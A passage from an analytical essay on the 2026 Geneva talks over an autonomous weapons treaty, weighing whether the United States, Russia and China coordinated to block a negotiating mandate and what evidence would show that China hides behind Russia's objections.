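In 2026 the United States was a more obvious partner for Russia in Geneva than China was. Russia and the United States pushed to weaken the expert group's text in September, voted against the General Assembly's resolution in October and opposed a negotiating mandate in November. They hold nearly the same position on a treaty, and their policies have the same effect because either country can block a protocol.

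It is less clear whether the United States and Russia coordinated. Their delegations sought similar deletions on the same night, but they may have agreed on a list or only disliked the same clauses. The two countries were hardly allies in general, and in May 2026 Putin joined Xi in calling the United States irresponsible for its conduct after the New START nuclear treaty expired. Their alignment on autonomous weapons is also recent, since Washington had not opposed the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2023 or 2024.

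Russia and the United States voted together and blocked the same text in 2026. If that were enough to make a bloc, they would have formed one without China. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes *The Guardian*'s account, lists China and Iran alongside European and NATO states, including Ukraine, and blames the collapse on Russia. A government can apparently have close relations with Moscow without sharing its position on this treaty.

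On 27 September, Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed *The Washington Post*'s report under a headline that named both the United States and Russia as having weakened the safety clauses. The story repeated experts' warnings that weak rules could lead to more civilian harm and less accountability. If Beijing had wanted to protect Russia, an editor could easily have left Russia out of the headline and run the story as one about the United States.

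Still, one news story is weak evidence of policy. Xinhua attributed the claims to the *Post* and added no criticism by a Chinese official. The story ended with several sentences about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and nothing comparable about Russia, so the United States was probably the main target. The story does show that solidarity with Russia did not require Xinhua to stay silent about Russia's conduct in Geneva. Russian state media were more protective, since Sputnik's Chinese-language service left Russia's objections out of its report on the November outcome.

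### Whether China hides behind Russia

A more suspicious account is that China can look cooperative because Russia does the blocking. China says it would accept a protocol, Russia prevents one, and China stays free to develop autonomous weapons without taking the blame. Blocking does little further harm to Russia's reputation among treaty supporters, which is already poor. The two governments wouldn't need to coordinate, because China could expect Russia to object.

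China plausibly benefits in this way, and its voting record in the General Assembly gives the account some support. Russia has no veto there, so China can't rely on it to stop a resolution. If China strongly wanted a treaty, it would probably have voted yes in 2023 and 2025 instead of abstaining. But it could also have voted no if it wanted to prevent one.

It is much harder to show that China wants Russia to obstruct the talks. Split votes are no help, because two governments that had secretly divided the work between them would also vote differently. Better evidence would include:

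- records of the bilateral consultations in which Chinese officials encouraged Russia to object, or learned of its objections in advance and welcomed them
- drafts or notes from the closed meetings of November 2026 that show whether China defended the word "negotiate" when Russia attacked it
- new Chinese objections that appear only when Russia seems ready to compromise

China has not visibly pressured Russia over autonomous weapons, but this is weaker evidence of a bloc than it looks, because Beijing may not care enough about the issue to use its influence. China does have some leverage, since Lozinskaya (2026) notes that after the May summit Moscow hoped to run its main AI model on Chinese chips. Lozinskaya also reports that Xi did not approve a gas pipeline Putin wanted, so China is willing to disappoint Moscow when its own interests are at stake.

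China also didn't need Russia in particular, since the United States opposed a binding mandate too.

China could weaken the suspicion by publishing a full draft protocol, as it did with Russia for space weapons, or by accepting the September definition as the basis for one. It could also say which conditions would make a treaty "ripe". If it did none of these and raised its first serious objections only after Russia and the United States had agreed to binding rules, the suspicion would look justified.
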